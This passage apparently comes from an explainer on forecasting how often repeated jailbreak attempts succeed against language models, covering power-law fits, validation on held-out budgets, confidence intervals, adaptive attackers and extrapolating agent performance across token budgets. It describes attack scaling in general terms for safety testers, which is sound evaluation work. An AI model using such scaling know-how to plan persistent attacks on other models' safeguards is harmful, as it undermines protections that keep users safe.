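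Later papers build on this method. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) forecasts the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a p above some threshold. It uses 30% of 7,725 prompts to make predictions about the other 70%, a set only about 2.3 times as large. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fits a line through the highest risk scores, as Jones and colleagues did, then trains the model so that the forecasts become more accurate.

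All these forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the model's replies. Such attackers could find prompts much more dangerous than the worst random prompt is forecast to be.

### Checking a forecast before using it

A tester should plot the attack's failure rate with both axes logarithmic. On a plot with linear axes, success rates of 99% and 99.9% look almost the same, although the attack fails on ten times as many requests at 99%. Bends and plateaus are also easier to see on the logarithmic plot.

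The next step is to fit several formulas to the results at smaller budgets and see which best predicts the results at the largest ones. The ratio between the fitted and tested budgets should match that of the intended forecast, so someone who has made 10,000 attempts and wants to predict success at 100,000 should fit the formulas to the first 1,000 and test them at 10,000. The fit must use only those first 1,000 attempts, and requests still unbroken at that point should count as unresolved, not as impossible to break.

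A good result on this test makes the forecast more credible but doesn't prove that the curve will keep its shape. Kazdan and colleagues note that AI companies need forecasts for budgets several powers of ten beyond those in their tests.

Forecasts should also come with an interval. Feng and colleagues calculate one from the uncertainty in the exponent. If the 95% interval for the exponent in the opening example runs from 0.24 to 0.36, the predicted success rate at 10,000 attempts runs from 80% to 89%. At a million attempts, it runs from 93% to 98%. This interval is narrower in percentage points, but the predicted number of unbroken requests varies by a factor of three.

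This interval assumes that the measured 40% is exact and the power law is correct. Repeating the whole fit on random resamples of the requests would account for the uncertainty in the 40%, but not the uncertainty about the formula. To show how much the choice of formula matters, a tester can report the predictions of every formula that passed the test on the largest budgets, along with a version that includes a plateau.

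### Forecasting agents from cheap runs

Much less is known about whether short agent runs can predict the results of long ones. AISI lists this as an open question and is developing methods for it.

Success is easier to forecast for more runs than for longer ones. If the runs are independent and have the same token limit, the methods for repeated attempts apply. But a short run may end before the agent reaches the steps that decide whether it succeeds. No model finished The Last Ones with a limit of 10 million tokens, and those failures alone couldn't show that some models would finish it with 100 million.

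Partial progress on a task gives some information about success at untested budgets. The time a skilled human needs for the task could also help testers choose a token budget, but only roughly, because tasks that take people equally long vary a lot in the tokens they need.

Another possibility is to extrapolate the 80% time horizon. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, a sixfold increase. If another 20-fold increase in budget had the same effect, the horizon would reach about 24 hours at a billion tokens. That forecast uses data from only two budgets, and the curve could level off long before a billion tokens.

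Some agent curves level off soon after a steep rise. On two sets of software tasks, AISI found that increasing tokens from 1 million to 10 million raised performance by about 25%. On one of those sets, SWE-Bench Pro, performance barely rose between 16 million and 30 million tokens, so extending the earlier trend would probably have greatly overestimated performance at 30 million.

For now, AISI tests models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which would give an agent enough tokens to show what it can do. To find them, it checks whether a model still solves harder tasks as its budget grows, which requires some expensive runs.
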